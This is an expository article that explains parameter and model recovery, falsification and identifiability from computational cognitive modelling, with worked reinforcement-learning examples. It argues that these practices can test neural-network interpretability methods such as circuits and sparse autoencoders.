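# Model and parameter recovery from cognitive science as a test of interpretability methods

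## Why a good fit does not show that the mechanism is right

Computational cognitive science studies the mind by writing equations that predict what a person will do next from what that person sees and has experienced. A set of such equations is a cognitive model. Its free quantities, such as a learning rate, are its parameters, and researchers estimate them by searching for the values that bring the model closest to the recorded behaviour. Researchers cannot observe a participant's true learning rate, or even confirm that the participant has one, so they test the estimation procedure on artificial data generated by a mechanism they chose themselves. In parameter recovery, they check whether the procedure finds the parameter values they used, and in model recovery, they check whether it identifies the model they used from among several.

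Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside neural networks, have a similar problem. Their methods produce candidate mechanisms, usually with a score for how well each one matches the network, but a high score does not establish that the network works that way. Psychologists have long argued about this problem, and their simplest experiments illustrate it well.

### A model of learning from reward

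*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses the two-armed bandit task as its running example. A participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. Each machine pays 1 with some fixed probability and otherwise 0, and the participant must learn by trial and error which one pays more often. In the example, the machines pay on 20 and 80 percent of plays, and the participant makes 1,000 choices.

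A standard model of this task has a learning part and a choosing part. The learning part, the Rescorla-Wagner rule, keeps an estimate Q of what each machine is worth. After a play that pays r, the estimate for the machine just played changes as follows:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the machine's payout minus the model's current estimate. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error added to the estimate. With α = 0.1 and a starting value of 0, the estimate rises to 0.1 after one win and 0.19 after a second, then falls to 0.171 after a loss. With α = 1, the estimate equals the last payout.

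The choosing part is the softmax rule, which gives machine k the probability

p(k) = exp(βQ(k)) / Σᵢ exp(βQ(i))

where the sum runs over all the machines. The parameter β, the inverse temperature, controls how strictly choices follow the estimates. At β = 0 the model tosses a coin, and as β grows it picks the machine with the higher estimate almost every time. Suppose the estimates have settled at 0.8 and 0.2. With β = 1 the model picks the better machine on about 65 percent of trials, and with β = 5 on about 95 percent.

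To estimate α and β from a real participant, Wilson and Collins use maximum likelihood. For a given pair of values, the researcher goes through the record trial by trial. At each trial the model receives the choices and payouts so far and assigns a probability to the choice that the participant made next. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-likelihood:

LL(α, β) = Σₜ log p(cₜ | choices and payouts before t, α, β)

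The fitted values are those that make this sum of log probabilities as large as possible. Researchers use logarithms because the product of a thousand numbers below 1 can round to zero on a computer. A model that gives every observed choice a probability of 0.5 scores about −693 over 1,000 trials, and one that gives every observed choice a probability of 0.8 scores about −223. The search can stop at a local maximum, so researchers usually repeat it from many random starting points.

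Some researchers compare the fitted parameter values of patients and healthy volunteers; others look for brain signals that rise and fall with the model's prediction errors. Both uses assume that people learn roughly as the model's equations describe. A high log-likelihood is weak evidence for that, because the model receives the participant's real history at every step and only has to predict the next choice.

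### A better fit from the wrong mechanism

*The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin, 2017) gives an example in which one-step guessing selects the wrong model. The example replaces the participant with a simulated reinforcement learner, which learns values from reward much as just described. The learner had a learning rate of 0.1 and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in its value estimates. It chose between two symbols that gave rewards with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and after 15 trials these probabilities swapped without warning.

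Palminteri and colleagues then fitted two simple models to the agent's choices. The win-stay-lose-shift model tends to repeat a choice that was just rewarded and to switch after one that was not. The repetition model tends to repeat its last choice whatever the outcome. Each has a single parameter, the probability P of following its rule, so a complexity penalty could not favour either model.

The repetition model fitted better than win-stay-lose-shift. An agent with a learning rate of 0.1 changes its estimates only a little after each payout, so it mostly repeats its last choice. Even the good symbol fails to pay on one trial in five. Win-stay-lose-shift predicts a switch after each of those failures, but the agent usually chooses the same symbol again, as the repetition model predicts. Palminteri and colleagues compare the repetition model to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be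 like today's, which beats chance but does not explain how weather comes about.

Then they ran both fitted models on the task from the beginning, with each continuing from its own choices instead of the agent's. The repetition model could not follow the reversal because its choices do not depend on payouts. If x is the probability that it picks the first symbol on one trial, the probability on the next trial is Px + (1 − P)(1 − x), which is 2P − 1 times as far from one half. Unless P is exactly 0 or 1, the choice rate therefore drifts to 50 percent and stays there, whichever symbol is paying.

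Palminteri and colleagues call success at one-step predictions predictive performance, and success at producing the behaviour from scratch generative performance. They would reject a model whose simulations lack the effect under study, however well it compares with its rivals. Passing this test is much weaker evidence, because a wrong model can pass too. Win-stay-lose-shift responds to the reversal but uses only the last payout, while the agent that made the data draws on many past payouts. Win-stay-lose-shift also fits worse than a model that ignores reward, and Wilson and Collins remark that researchers should take this as a sign that something is missing from it.

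In a second comparison in the same article, a nearly correct model had a lower likelihood than a wrong one. The nearly correct model was a standard reinforcement learner without the agent's internal noise. The wrong one was a response-history model, which bases each choice on a weighted average of recent choices. Only the reinforcement learner matched the agent's choice rates before and after the reversal. But the agent's internal noise had made its successive choices depend on one another more than the standard learner allows, and predicting that dependence raised the response-history model's likelihood more than missing the reversal lowered it. Likelihood reflects how well a model predicts every regularity in the data, including those unrelated to the researcher's question.

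How well a model fits also depends on how random the behaviour is. Wilson and Collins simulated two agents that had to learn which of three actions to take for each of three stimuli. One agent could see the stimuli, while the other was blind to them and learned only which action earned the most reward overall. When they fitted a model that uses the stimuli to both agents, it assigned higher probabilities to the choices of the blind agent, whose mechanism it does not share, because that agent chose less randomly. Simulation revealed the mismatch here as well, because the model with parameters fitted to the blind agent learned the task better than that agent had.

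These checks are not hard to run, but few people ran them at the time. Palminteri and colleagues surveyed about 300 articles published since 2009 in leading journals and found that up to 82 percent of the computational studies reported no simulations.

Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, had already made a more general objection. They argued that a good fit leaves out three things a reader needs to know to decide how far to believe a theory: how flexible the theory is, meaning how many results it could not have fitted; how variable the data are, since noisy data rule out very little; and how likely other results were in the first place. Wilson and Collins explain overfitting with the extreme case of flexibility, a "model" with one parameter per trial, set to whatever the participant chose on that trial. Such a model would fit any participant's choices perfectly.

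Rodgers and Rowe disagreed and listed six theories, including Kepler's, that they said had won acceptance through good fits. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler accepted the three examples from outside psychology as good practice. They said anyone could see what those theories excluded, so they could also see that the data might have contradicted them. A good fit is therefore some evidence for a model if the data could plausibly have contradicted it. This is difficult to judge by inspection when a model has many parts, as neural networks do.

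### The terms of interpretability

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and the numbers these units produce for a particular input are called its activations. The most direct way to study activations is with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from them, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. High accuracy can have more than one explanation. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, discuss the worry that a powerful enough probe can memorise the answers, whatever the network contains. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that a network may carry information that it never uses.

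A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers test this claim by ablation, which means replacing a component's signal with zero, with its average, or with the signal from another input, and seeing what changes. Faithfulness measures how well the circuit preserves the network's output when researchers ablate everything outside it. One common version is the negative Kullback-Leibler divergence from the intact network's output to the circuit's. The divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, so a perfect match scores 0 and any mismatch scores below 0.

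A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on activations instead of components. It is a separate model trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise. Its closest counterpart to goodness of fit is reconstruction, which measures how close the sum comes to the original activations. Hu and colleagues point out that the same activations could be broken up into other features.

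Faithfulness scores can also rank the worse of two circuits higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that four automatic search methods had found for four tasks in pretrained language models. Depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduced the network's behaviour less well on fresh prompts in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs. Some disagreement is expected, because faithfulness is calculated from whole output distributions and the behavioural measure only from the answers. Geng and colleagues trace part of it to ablation itself. The remaining components receive replacement signals and compute under conditions that never occur in the intact network, so a circuit may score well because it happens to work under those conditions.

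### What corresponds to what

| Cognitive modelling | Interpretability |
|---|---|
| Participant | Trained network |
| Recorded choices | Outputs and activations |
| Fitted cognitive model | Proposed explanation, such as a circuit or a dictionary of features |
| Fitting procedure, such as maximum likelihood | Discovery method, such as an automatic circuit search or the training of an SAE |
| Goodness of fit | Faithfulness or reconstruction |
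| Simulated participant | Network with a planted mechanism |

The parallel fails in two places, and the first favours interpretability. A psychologist sees a participant's choices and perhaps a blurred picture of brain activity, whereas an interpretability researcher can observe a network completely and intervene on it in any way. For this reason, Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, recommended that neuroscientists test their own tools on artificial networks. The repetition model and the reinforcement learner would be easy to tell apart if the psychologist could directly change a payout signal or a stored value.

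The second difference makes it harder to create test cases for interpretability methods. A cognitive model generates its own test data. The researcher sets α to 0.3 and β to 4, runs two equations a thousand times, and has a simulated participant whose mechanism is known. A proposed circuit is only part of a network and produces no data by itself. To make a test case, researchers must build the mechanism into a network, by setting the weights directly or by training the network towards it, and then confirm that the network really uses it. The resulting network may also differ from those that ordinary training produces.

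### Neuroscience methods on a known machine

Complete access does not guarantee understanding either. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor from the era of the Apple I and the first Atari consoles. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their wiring, accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. Textbooks give the correct explanation of how the processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded signals then move numbers between small stores called registers or send them to an arithmetic unit made of adders, which are made of logic gates.

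Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour. They first used lesions, the neuroscientist's version of ablation, disabling one transistor at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining few hundred were needed by only one game. Calling one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be wrong, because the transistors perform elementary operations that are not specific to any game.

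The other methods did about as well. Some transistors switched on at rates that varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as some visual neurons respond to particular stimuli, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording display has a direct role in setting brightness. Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another signal, correctly detected the registers' influence on the accumulator, where the chip collects its results, but for Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six time courses, which revealed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Those are real variables, but finding them did little to explain how the chip processes an instruction. No method recovered the hierarchy from gates to adders to arithmetic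 unit that students learn.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a microprocessor is not a brain. Starting up a game also mixes so many operations that the effects of any lesion would be hard to interpret, but they reply that the same is true of nearly everything an animal does in a laboratory. A more serious limitation is that they judged success against their own idea of a satisfying explanation. The study shows convincingly that these methods can mislead, but it does not give an error rate for any of them.

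*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the reverse test, in which a researcher runs a complete analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism and still gets an explanation. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a common statistical procedure showed apparent activity in a dead salmon.

Others have proposed that interpretability borrow more than warnings from the sciences of the mind. Budding and Zednik (2024) argue in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?* that explanations of AI systems should be cognitive models, because a good explanation has to reproduce the system's behaviour and show where to intervene. Davies and Khakzar compare recent work on neural networks with psychology's shift in the 1960s from studying stimulus and response to studying mental representation. Hu and colleagues borrow distinctions between kinds of evidence from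 neuroscience, including the distinction between showing that a component affects the output and showing what the component does. Showing what it does is harder than it sounds, because other components can partly compensate for an ablated one.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) come closest to a recovery test in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. They want researchers to compare each proposed mechanism with plausible rivals and to ask how likely their method would be to expose a false proposal. They suggest checking this by trying the methods on systems whose design is known. One such system can prove that a method fails, but estimating how often it fails takes many systems with deliberately varied mechanisms. Cognitive scientists can create as many as they need by simulating participants. They now test automated research in the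 same way. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes recovery tests in which AUTO-PSYCH, a system that searches for cognitive models by itself, had to recover a model that the researchers had held out.

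## Parameter recovery

A parameter recovery study has four steps:

1. Choose true values for the parameters, usually by drawing them at random from some range.
2. Simulate the experiment with those values, keeping the number of trials and the payout rules of the real one.
3. Fit the model to the simulated data, with the same code that will later process the real data.
4. Compare the fitted values with the true ones.

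Researchers repeat parameter recovery for hundreds or thousands of simulated participants, because one participant's lucky choices can look like faster learning. Interpretability researchers follow the same steps when they plant known features in artificial data and check whether a sparse autoencoder finds them.

### Reading the results

Wilson and Collins advise plotting recovered values against true values, with one dot per simulated participant. If recovery is perfect, every dot lies on the diagonal. The correlation between true and recovered values is a useful summary of the plot, but it does not measure bias, the average difference between the recovered value and the true one. A procedure that always returned half the true learning rate would have a correlation of 1, even though its estimate would be wrong for every participant. The plot also shows whether recovery works only in part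 of the parameter's range.

The correlation depends on how widely the true values are spread, too. If they have standard deviation σ, and fitting adds an independent random error with standard deviation s, the correlation is

r = σ / √(σ² + s²)

Suppose a procedure recovers the learning rate with an error of 0.1. If the true learning rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, σ is about 0.29 and the correlation is 0.94. If they are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.4, σ is about 0.06 and the correlation drops to 0.5, although the procedure is just as accurate.

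A researcher can also check whether the recovered parameters correlate with one another. If the researcher drew α and β independently, any correlation among the recovered values comes from the fitting. Usually it means that the parameters trade off. When the estimate of α is too high, the estimate of β tends to be too low, and the two errors nearly cancel in the predicted choices. If the researcher then found that participants who learn faster also choose more randomly, the fitting procedure might have produced that correlation. Wilson and Collins suggest rewriting the model in terms of different parameters or redesigning the experiment, and reporting the trade-off if neither helps.

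*A computational signature of self-other mergence in Borderline Personality Disorder* includes such a check. Its model has one parameter for how much learning about oneself affects learning about another person, and a second for the reverse effect. Among the participants, the fitted values of the two had a correlation of −0.19. In simulated data, the recovered value of one was uncorrelated with the true value of the other, which makes the fitting procedure a less likely source of that correlation. Recovery of each parameter was modest, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.53 between true and recovered values. These rose to 0.85 and 0.82 in the quarter of simulations in which choices were least random.

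When recovery is poor, Wilson and Collins suspect either a bug in the code, which they say is fairly likely in their experience, or an experiment that yields too little data. A recovery study can reveal the second problem before anyone collects data. For example, a researcher who expects patients to learn more slowly than healthy volunteers can simulate both groups with the expected difference, fit the model to both, and count how often a statistical test detects the difference. *Quantifying the effects of prospective memory and ongoing task difficulty* likewise compares recovery analysis to a power analysis, the usual way to calculate whether an experiment is large enough.

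### A thousand simulated learners

Wilson and Collins ran a recovery study of the Rescorla-Wagner model with the two slot machines described earlier. They simulated 1,000 learners making 1,000 choices each. For each learner, they drew α uniformly between 0 and 1 and β from an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, then fitted both by maximum likelihood.

Recovered and true values agreed fairly well overall, but the fits recovered β accurately only when it was between about 1 and 10. This range follows from the softmax rule. Once a learner's estimates have settled at the machines' payout rates of 0.8 and 0.2, a learner with β = 10 picks the worse machine about 2.5 times in 1,000 choices, and one with β = 20 about once in 160,000. Learners with β = 20 and β = 30 will therefore almost certainly make the same choices once they have learned which machine is better, so only their first few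 choices can distinguish them. A learner with β = 0.1, by contrast, picks the better machine 51.5 percent of the time. Over 1,000 choices, chance alone moves that figure by about 1.6 percentage points, so this learner is hard to distinguish from one choosing at random.

Wilson and Collins also identified the learners whose recovered α was off by more than 0.25, and found that α was recovered less accurately when β was outside the good range. The learning rate affects behaviour only through the value estimates. If choices hardly depend on those estimates, as at very low β, the data contain almost no information about the learning rate.

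How much these failures matter depends on the β values of the people in the experiment. An exponential distribution with a mean of 10 puts about 37 percent of simulated learners above 10 and another 10 percent below 1, so the procedure recovers β less well for nearly half of them. This does not matter if real volunteers have values between 2 and 8, but it does if many of them have values above 10. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend simulating over the range found by fitting the real data, or over the range in earlier studies if there are no data yet. For an entirely new model, they recommend the widest plausible range. They warn against testing only the values that the procedure can recover.

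Matching the simulated range to the fitted values can mislead, because those values come from the procedure being tested. If the procedure cannot distinguish a β of 15 from a β of 40, a participant with a fitted β near 40 may have a true β near 15. It is therefore sensible to simulate somewhat beyond the fitted range on both sides.

### What an omitted parameter does

In the study just described, the simulated learners followed exactly the model that Wilson and Collins fitted to them. In another example they broke that match. They gave the learners a preference for the machine on the left, a side bias B, which acts as a bonus added to that machine's value:

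p(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(Q_right − Q_left − B)))

The learners played ten pairs of machines for 50 trials each, with the better machine sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Wilson and Collins then fitted the original model, which lacks B, and a model that includes it. Including B greatly improved the recovery of both α and β, even though few researchers would care about a side bias in a study of learning, and Wilson and Collins call such parameters "unimportant".

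Leaving B out of the model distorts the fitted values of the other parameters. Suppose a learner has β = 5 and B = 0.2, and its estimates for the two machines have settled at 0.8 and 0.2. It picks the better machine 98 percent of the time when that machine is on the left and 88 percent when it is on the right. A model without B would need a β of 6.7 to produce the first figure and 3.3 to produce the second. Because it has only one β, the fitted value is a compromise, and the rest of the pattern is treated as noise. The fitted learning rate is distorted too. At the start of each block, the learner's estimates are equal but it already favors the left machine, which looks like fast learning when the left machine is better and slow learning when the right one is.

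This is misspecification, where none of the fitted models matches the process that generated the data. An ordinary recovery study of the model without B could not have revealed the problem, because its simulated learners would have had no side bias for the fit to misattribute. The researcher would then have trusted distorted estimates from real people who do prefer one side. Wilson and Collins saw the distortion only because they simulated data with one model and fitted another.

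### How uneven recovery is in practice

Even without misspecification, recovery varies enormously between models and experiments. The most systematic evidence concerns inter-temporal choice, where people choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, such as $100 today or $150 in three months. In the hyperbolic model, a reward x that arrives after a delay t has the value

V = x / (1 + kt)

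where the discount rate k measures impatience. A second parameter sets how consistently the person picks the option with the higher value, much as β does in the softmax rule. Researchers treat k as a personal trait. They have compared it between heroin users and other people, for instance, and related it to brain activity.

Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023), in *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, tested 11 models of inter-temporal choice on three sets of choices from earlier experiments. They first fitted every model to the real participants' choices and drew the true parameter values for their simulations from those fits, so that the simulated range matched the real one. For each model and set of choices, they simulated 100 combinations of parameter values 100 times each, for a total of 330,000 simulated participants.

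Recovery was best with a set of 380 choices that combined many amounts with many delays. With this set, correlations between true and recovered values were between 0.85 and 0.98 for the hyperbolic model and the equally simple exponential model. Three of the more complicated models each had at least one parameter with a correlation below 0.1. One of these, the additive utility model, had described the real participants' choices best in the other two data sets, so the model that fits best may have parameters that can't be recovered reliably.

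Even the simple models, hyperbolic and exponential, did badly with the choices in a popular 27-item questionnaire, where their correlations fell to between 0.33 and 0.51. A single choice gives little information about k. Under the hyperbolic model, a person who prefers $150 in three months to $100 today probably reveals only that k is below about 0.0056 per day, the rate at which the two options are equally attractive.

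The third set had 300 choices per person, tailored to each participant to bring out particular effects, but k could not be recovered from it at all. Ballard and colleagues suggest this happened because the answers were so one-sided that a wide range of parameter values could have produced them. On two-thirds of the items, most participants chose the same kind of option at least 85 percent of the time. The number of trials is therefore a poor guide to whether an experiment can measure a parameter.

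Ballard and colleagues also estimated each participant's parameters separately from three parts of the tailored set, and most of the estimates did not correlate reliably from one part to another. People may discount differently in different situations, or the disagreement may be only estimation error, since the tailored choices could not recover the parameters in simulation. It is impossible to tell which from these data. Ballard and colleagues advise researchers to test recovery for the exact set of choices they intend to use. They fitted each simulated participant separately and expect methods that pool information across participants to do better.

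Models of response times have similar trouble. In the leaky competing accumulator, evidence for each possible response builds up in its own accumulator, and the first to reach a threshold decides both the choice and the time it takes. Each accumulator leaks, so old evidence fades, and each inhibits the other. For two responses, the equations are

dx₁ = (v + Δv − γx₁ − κx₂) dt + noise

dx₂ = (v − Δv − γx₂ − κx₁) dt + noise

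where v is the input that both accumulators share, Δv is the advantage of the first response, γ is the leakage and κ is the inhibition.

Miletić, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Parameter recovery for the Leaky Competing Accumulator model*, found it "extremely difficult" to recover these parameters. The likelihood has no formula, so researchers must approximate it by simulation. Leakage, inhibition and the rate of accumulation also trade off strongly. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows part of the reason for this trade-off. Apart from noise, the gap between the accumulators changes at the rate 2Δv − (γ − κ)(x₁ − x₂), so raising leakage and inhibition by the same amount doesn't change how the gap behaves as long as both accumulators stay above zero. Their total does change, because it depends on γ + κ, but a larger input v can partly offset that. Miletić and colleagues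 recommend collecting very large amounts of data and restricting the parameters to a narrower range where possible.

Some of the difficulty came from the estimation method. Mestdagh, Verdonck and colleagues (2019), in *Prepaid parameter estimation without likelihoods*, simulated the model in advance at thousands of parameter settings and matched each new data set to this stored library. They recovered the parameters far better and found no sign that the two-response model is fundamentally impossible to estimate. The results are not strictly comparable, because Miletić and colleagues had studied a version with three responses. Still, they show that a poor recovery result applies to a particular combination of model, experiment and estimation method. A better method can sometimes reverse such a result, but no method can distinguish between two sets of parameter values that predict exactly the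 same data.

Researchers can also change the model or the experiment. In *Measuring Inhibition Using Evidence Accumulation Models*, Wang removed leakage from the accumulator and could then recover inhibition well. This requires assuming that evidence does not leak in real people. If it does, the estimates of inhibition may be distorted in the same way as β was by the missing side bias. In *A parameter recovery assessment of a wide class of evidence accumulation models*, Murrow and Holmes changed the experiment in their simulations of a related model. They tested it with both steady evidence and evidence that reverses partway through a decision, as when a flickering grid changes from mostly blue to mostly orange. How quickly someone forgets the blue evidence should be easier to measure once that evidence has become misleading.

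The parameters of newer models are not necessarily easier to recover. *A parameter recovery assessment of time-variant models of decision-making* covers five kinds of model in which people become less cautious, or more urgent, the longer a decision takes. Only two of the five had parameters that could be recovered adequately.

### Checking the stated uncertainty

So far each fit has produced a single best value. Bayesian methods instead start with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each parameter value is before seeing the data, and use the data to update it to a posterior. A learning rate might be estimated as 0.3, with a 95 percent interval from 0.2 to 0.4. A correlation between true and recovered values does not test whether such intervals have the right width.

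Checking one true value does not test it either. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, illustrate this with a single measurement of an unknown mean, where both the prior and the measurement error have a variance of 1. If the true mean is 0 and the measurement happens to be 2.1, the correct posterior is centred on 1.05 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the truth lies about 1.5 standard deviations from the centre. Faulty code that used variances of 10 would give the same centre with a standard deviation of 2.24. The truth would then lie less than half a standard deviation away, and the faulty code would seem to have done better. (The article misprints these standard deviations as 0.5 and 5.)

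Talts and colleagues propose simulation-based calibration as a remedy. The researcher draws many true values from the prior. For each one, they simulate a data set, draw, say, 99 samples from the fitted posterior, and count how many are smaller than the true value. This count, called the rank, can be anything from 0 to 99. If the model and the code are correct, every rank is equally likely, because the true value was drawn from the prior and so, given the data, has the same distribution as the posterior samples.

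The researcher then plots a histogram of the ranks. The histogram should be flat, and its shape helps to diagnose errors. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value too often falls below or above all the samples, so the ranks pile up at both ends. If they are too wide, the ranks pile up in the middle. Estimates that are systematically too high push the ranks towards 0.

A procedure can fail completely and still produce a flat histogram. Modrák and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, point out that earlier versions of the check could not detect a procedure that ignored the data and returned the prior. The true value and the samples would all be draws from the prior, so every rank would be equally likely. They solve this by also ranking other quantities, especially the likelihood of the simulated data. The true value produced those data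 and will usually explain them better than random draws from the prior, so its likelihood will rank near the top far too often.

Ordinary recovery plots would expose the same failure, because estimates that ignore the data cannot correlate with the true values. This is a good reason to report both recovery and calibration. In *CogFormer*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on simulated data to estimate the parameters of many related decision models. They report each parameter's recovery correlation and a measure of how well calibrated its posterior is.

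### Success as a best case

Ballard and colleagues stress that a model can describe people correctly even if nobody can estimate its parameters, so poor recovery is a reason to distrust the estimates but doesn't show that the theory is wrong. A procedure that cannot recover k from choices simulated with a known k has little chance of recovering it from people's choices.

Successful recovery in simulation is harder to extend to data from people. Talts and colleagues say that calibration checks only the computation, not whether the model is rich enough to capture the truth. Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a best-case scenario, because the simulated data came from the same model the researcher fitted, while the process behind real behaviour is probably more complicated than any model anyone could conceive. Maximum likelihood will return a learning rate for any record of choices,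 even that of a volunteer who ignored the payouts and pressed the same button out of habit.

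## Identifiability of parameters

When recovery fails, most researchers look for a bug or plan more trials. Sometimes neither can help, because different parameter values predict exactly the same behaviour. A model's parameters are structurally identifiable in a given experiment if this cannot happen, so that different values always imply different distributions of data:

p(data | θ) = p(data | θ′) for all possible data ⇒ θ = θ′

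Here θ is the full set of parameter values. This condition depends only on the model and the experiment, so a researcher can check it before testing anyone.

Parameters are practically identifiable if the available data are informative enough to tell their values apart. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) notes that this idea still has no agreed mathematical definition. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) requires every estimated parameter to have a finite confidence interval. This requirement is weak, since an interval for β from 2 to 60 is finite but of little use.

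### Two parameters that act as one

The Rescorla-Wagner model described earlier assumes that a payout of 1 is worth exactly 1 to everybody. To let people value it differently, a researcher can add a reward sensitivity ρ:

Q ← Q + α(ρr − Q)

Suppose all the estimates start at 0. Dividing the rule by ρ and writing q for Q/ρ gives

q ← q + α(r − q)

This is the original rule, with no ρ in it, so on every trial Q is ρ times q, the original model's estimate. The softmax rule multiplies Q by β, so the choice probabilities depend on βρq, and β and ρ affect behaviour only through their product. A learner with β = 5 and ρ = 1 behaves exactly like one with β = 2.5 and ρ = 2, so more trials would not distinguish them. If α is 0.1, one win raises Q to 0.1 for the first learner and 0.2 for the second. Both then have βQ = 0.5 and choose that machine again with probability 0.62.

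The learning rate escapes this problem, as van Maanen and Miletić (2020) point out in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*. (They print the ratio of β to reward sensitivity where their own learning rule gives the product.)

The result also depends on the starting value of Q. If the Q values start at 0.5, doubling ρ no longer doubles all of them, so β and ρ affect early choices differently and are identifiable. But they are identifiable only because the researcher has assumed a starting value. If the starting value is also a free parameter, doubling both it and ρ while halving β leaves behaviour unchanged.

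This affects how a fitted parameter can be interpreted. *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* (Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues, 2013) fitted models with a reward sensitivity ρ to 392 sessions of a reward-learning task. Depression and anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure, lowered reward sensitivity more than the learning rate, while a low dose of the dopamine drug pramipexole did the opposite. The models' softmax rule has no β, which is equivalent to fixing it at 1. The fitted choices therefore can't distinguish whether the lower ρ means that rewards are worth less to people with depression or that learned values have less influence on what they choose.

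### Two parameters that nearly act as one

Huys and colleagues also warn that reward sensitivity and the learning rate can partly stand in for each other, even though they are different in principle. The same is true of β and α. Consider one learner with α = 0.05 and β = 10, and another with α = 0.1 and β = 5. The other machine has never paid, so its estimate is 0. The learners choose the rewarded machine with these probabilities:

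| Rewards so far | α = 0.05, β = 10 | α = 0.1, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| 2 | 0.726 | 0.721 |
| 10 | 0.982 | 0.963 |

After n rewards in a row, βQ equals β(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ). While nα is small, this is close to nαβ, so early choices mainly constrain the product αβ, which is 0.5 for both learners. A researcher would need about 32,000 choices made after exactly two rewards for the gap between 0.726 and 0.721 to reach twice its standard error. After ten rewards, a few hundred choices would be enough. With further rewards, Q approaches 1 and βQ approaches β, so a researcher can estimate β by itself from late choices and then use the early choices to find α.

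These two parameters are structurally identifiable, but a task with very short blocks might never separate them in practice. The problem can also affect only part of a parameter's range. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) reports simulations in which the average estimate of a learning rate hardly changed as the true value rose above 0.5, and depended mostly on how noisy the decisions were.

### Finding the cause of a failed recovery

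*A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) recommends checking for structural non-identifiability before estimating any parameters, and says that a common error is to mistake it for a software or numerical fault. Algebra like that above is often enough to check a small model, and software can search for such equivalences in larger ones.

Simulation allows a further check, because the researcher knows the true parameter values and can calculate their log-likelihood. The best fit can never have a lower log-likelihood than the true values, so if the reported fit does, the optimizer has missed the maximum. Wilson and Collins suggest adding random starting points until the best log-likelihood stops improving.

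It is also suspicious if the fitted parameters have a much higher likelihood than the true ones. They normally fit somewhat better, because fitting adapts to chance patterns in the data, but with two identifiable parameters and plenty of data, the difference should exceed about 3 log units only one time in twenty. A larger difference that keeps growing with the number of trials suggests that the simulation and the fitting code implement different models. This check will miss a bug in code that both share.

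If the two log-likelihoods are nearly equal but the parameter values are far apart, the data do not distinguish between those values. The researcher can then simulate a far longer experiment to see whether the problem is structural.

| Cause | Log-likelihood of the fit, compared with the truth | Effect of many more trials |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer stops too early | Often lower | Does not cure it |
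| Simulation and fitting code disagree | Much higher | Estimates settle on wrong values |
| Structural non-identifiability | About the same | Estimates stay scattered |
| Too few or uninformative trials | About the same | Estimates approach the truth |

An experiment may need more trials than anyone would sit through, so the last row can still describe a serious problem.

### Fisher information

The Fisher information matrix measures how sharply the log-likelihood is expected to fall as the parameters move away from a given point. For choices between two options, its entries are

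Fᵢⱼ = Σₜ pₜ(1 − pₜ) · (∂zₜ/∂θᵢ) · (∂zₜ/∂θⱼ)

where pₜ is the probability of choosing the first option on trial t, and zₜ is β times the difference between the two estimates. The derivatives measure how much a small change in each parameter changes z. Each eigenvalue of the matrix is the curvature along one direction in parameter space, and the rank is the number of eigenvalues that are not zero. A large eigenvalue means that the data determine that combination of parameters well.

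In the model with β and ρ, suppose that α is known and that both parameters are measured on a logarithmic scale. Because z is proportional to βρ, its derivative with respect to either logarithm is z itself. All four entries of the matrix therefore equal S = Σₜ pₜ(1 − pₜ)zₜ². The eigenvalues are 2S and 0, so the rank is 1 although there are two parameters. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which log β rises as fast as log ρ falls, which keeps βρ constant.

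With α and β, neither eigenvalue is zero, but one can be very close to it. At α = 0.1 and β = 5, a choice after one reward and a choice after two give eigenvalues of about 0.46 and 0.000064, a ratio of about 7,200. Adding one choice after ten rewards reduces the ratio to about 76. The late choice helps because its relative sensitivity to α and β differs from that of the early choices.

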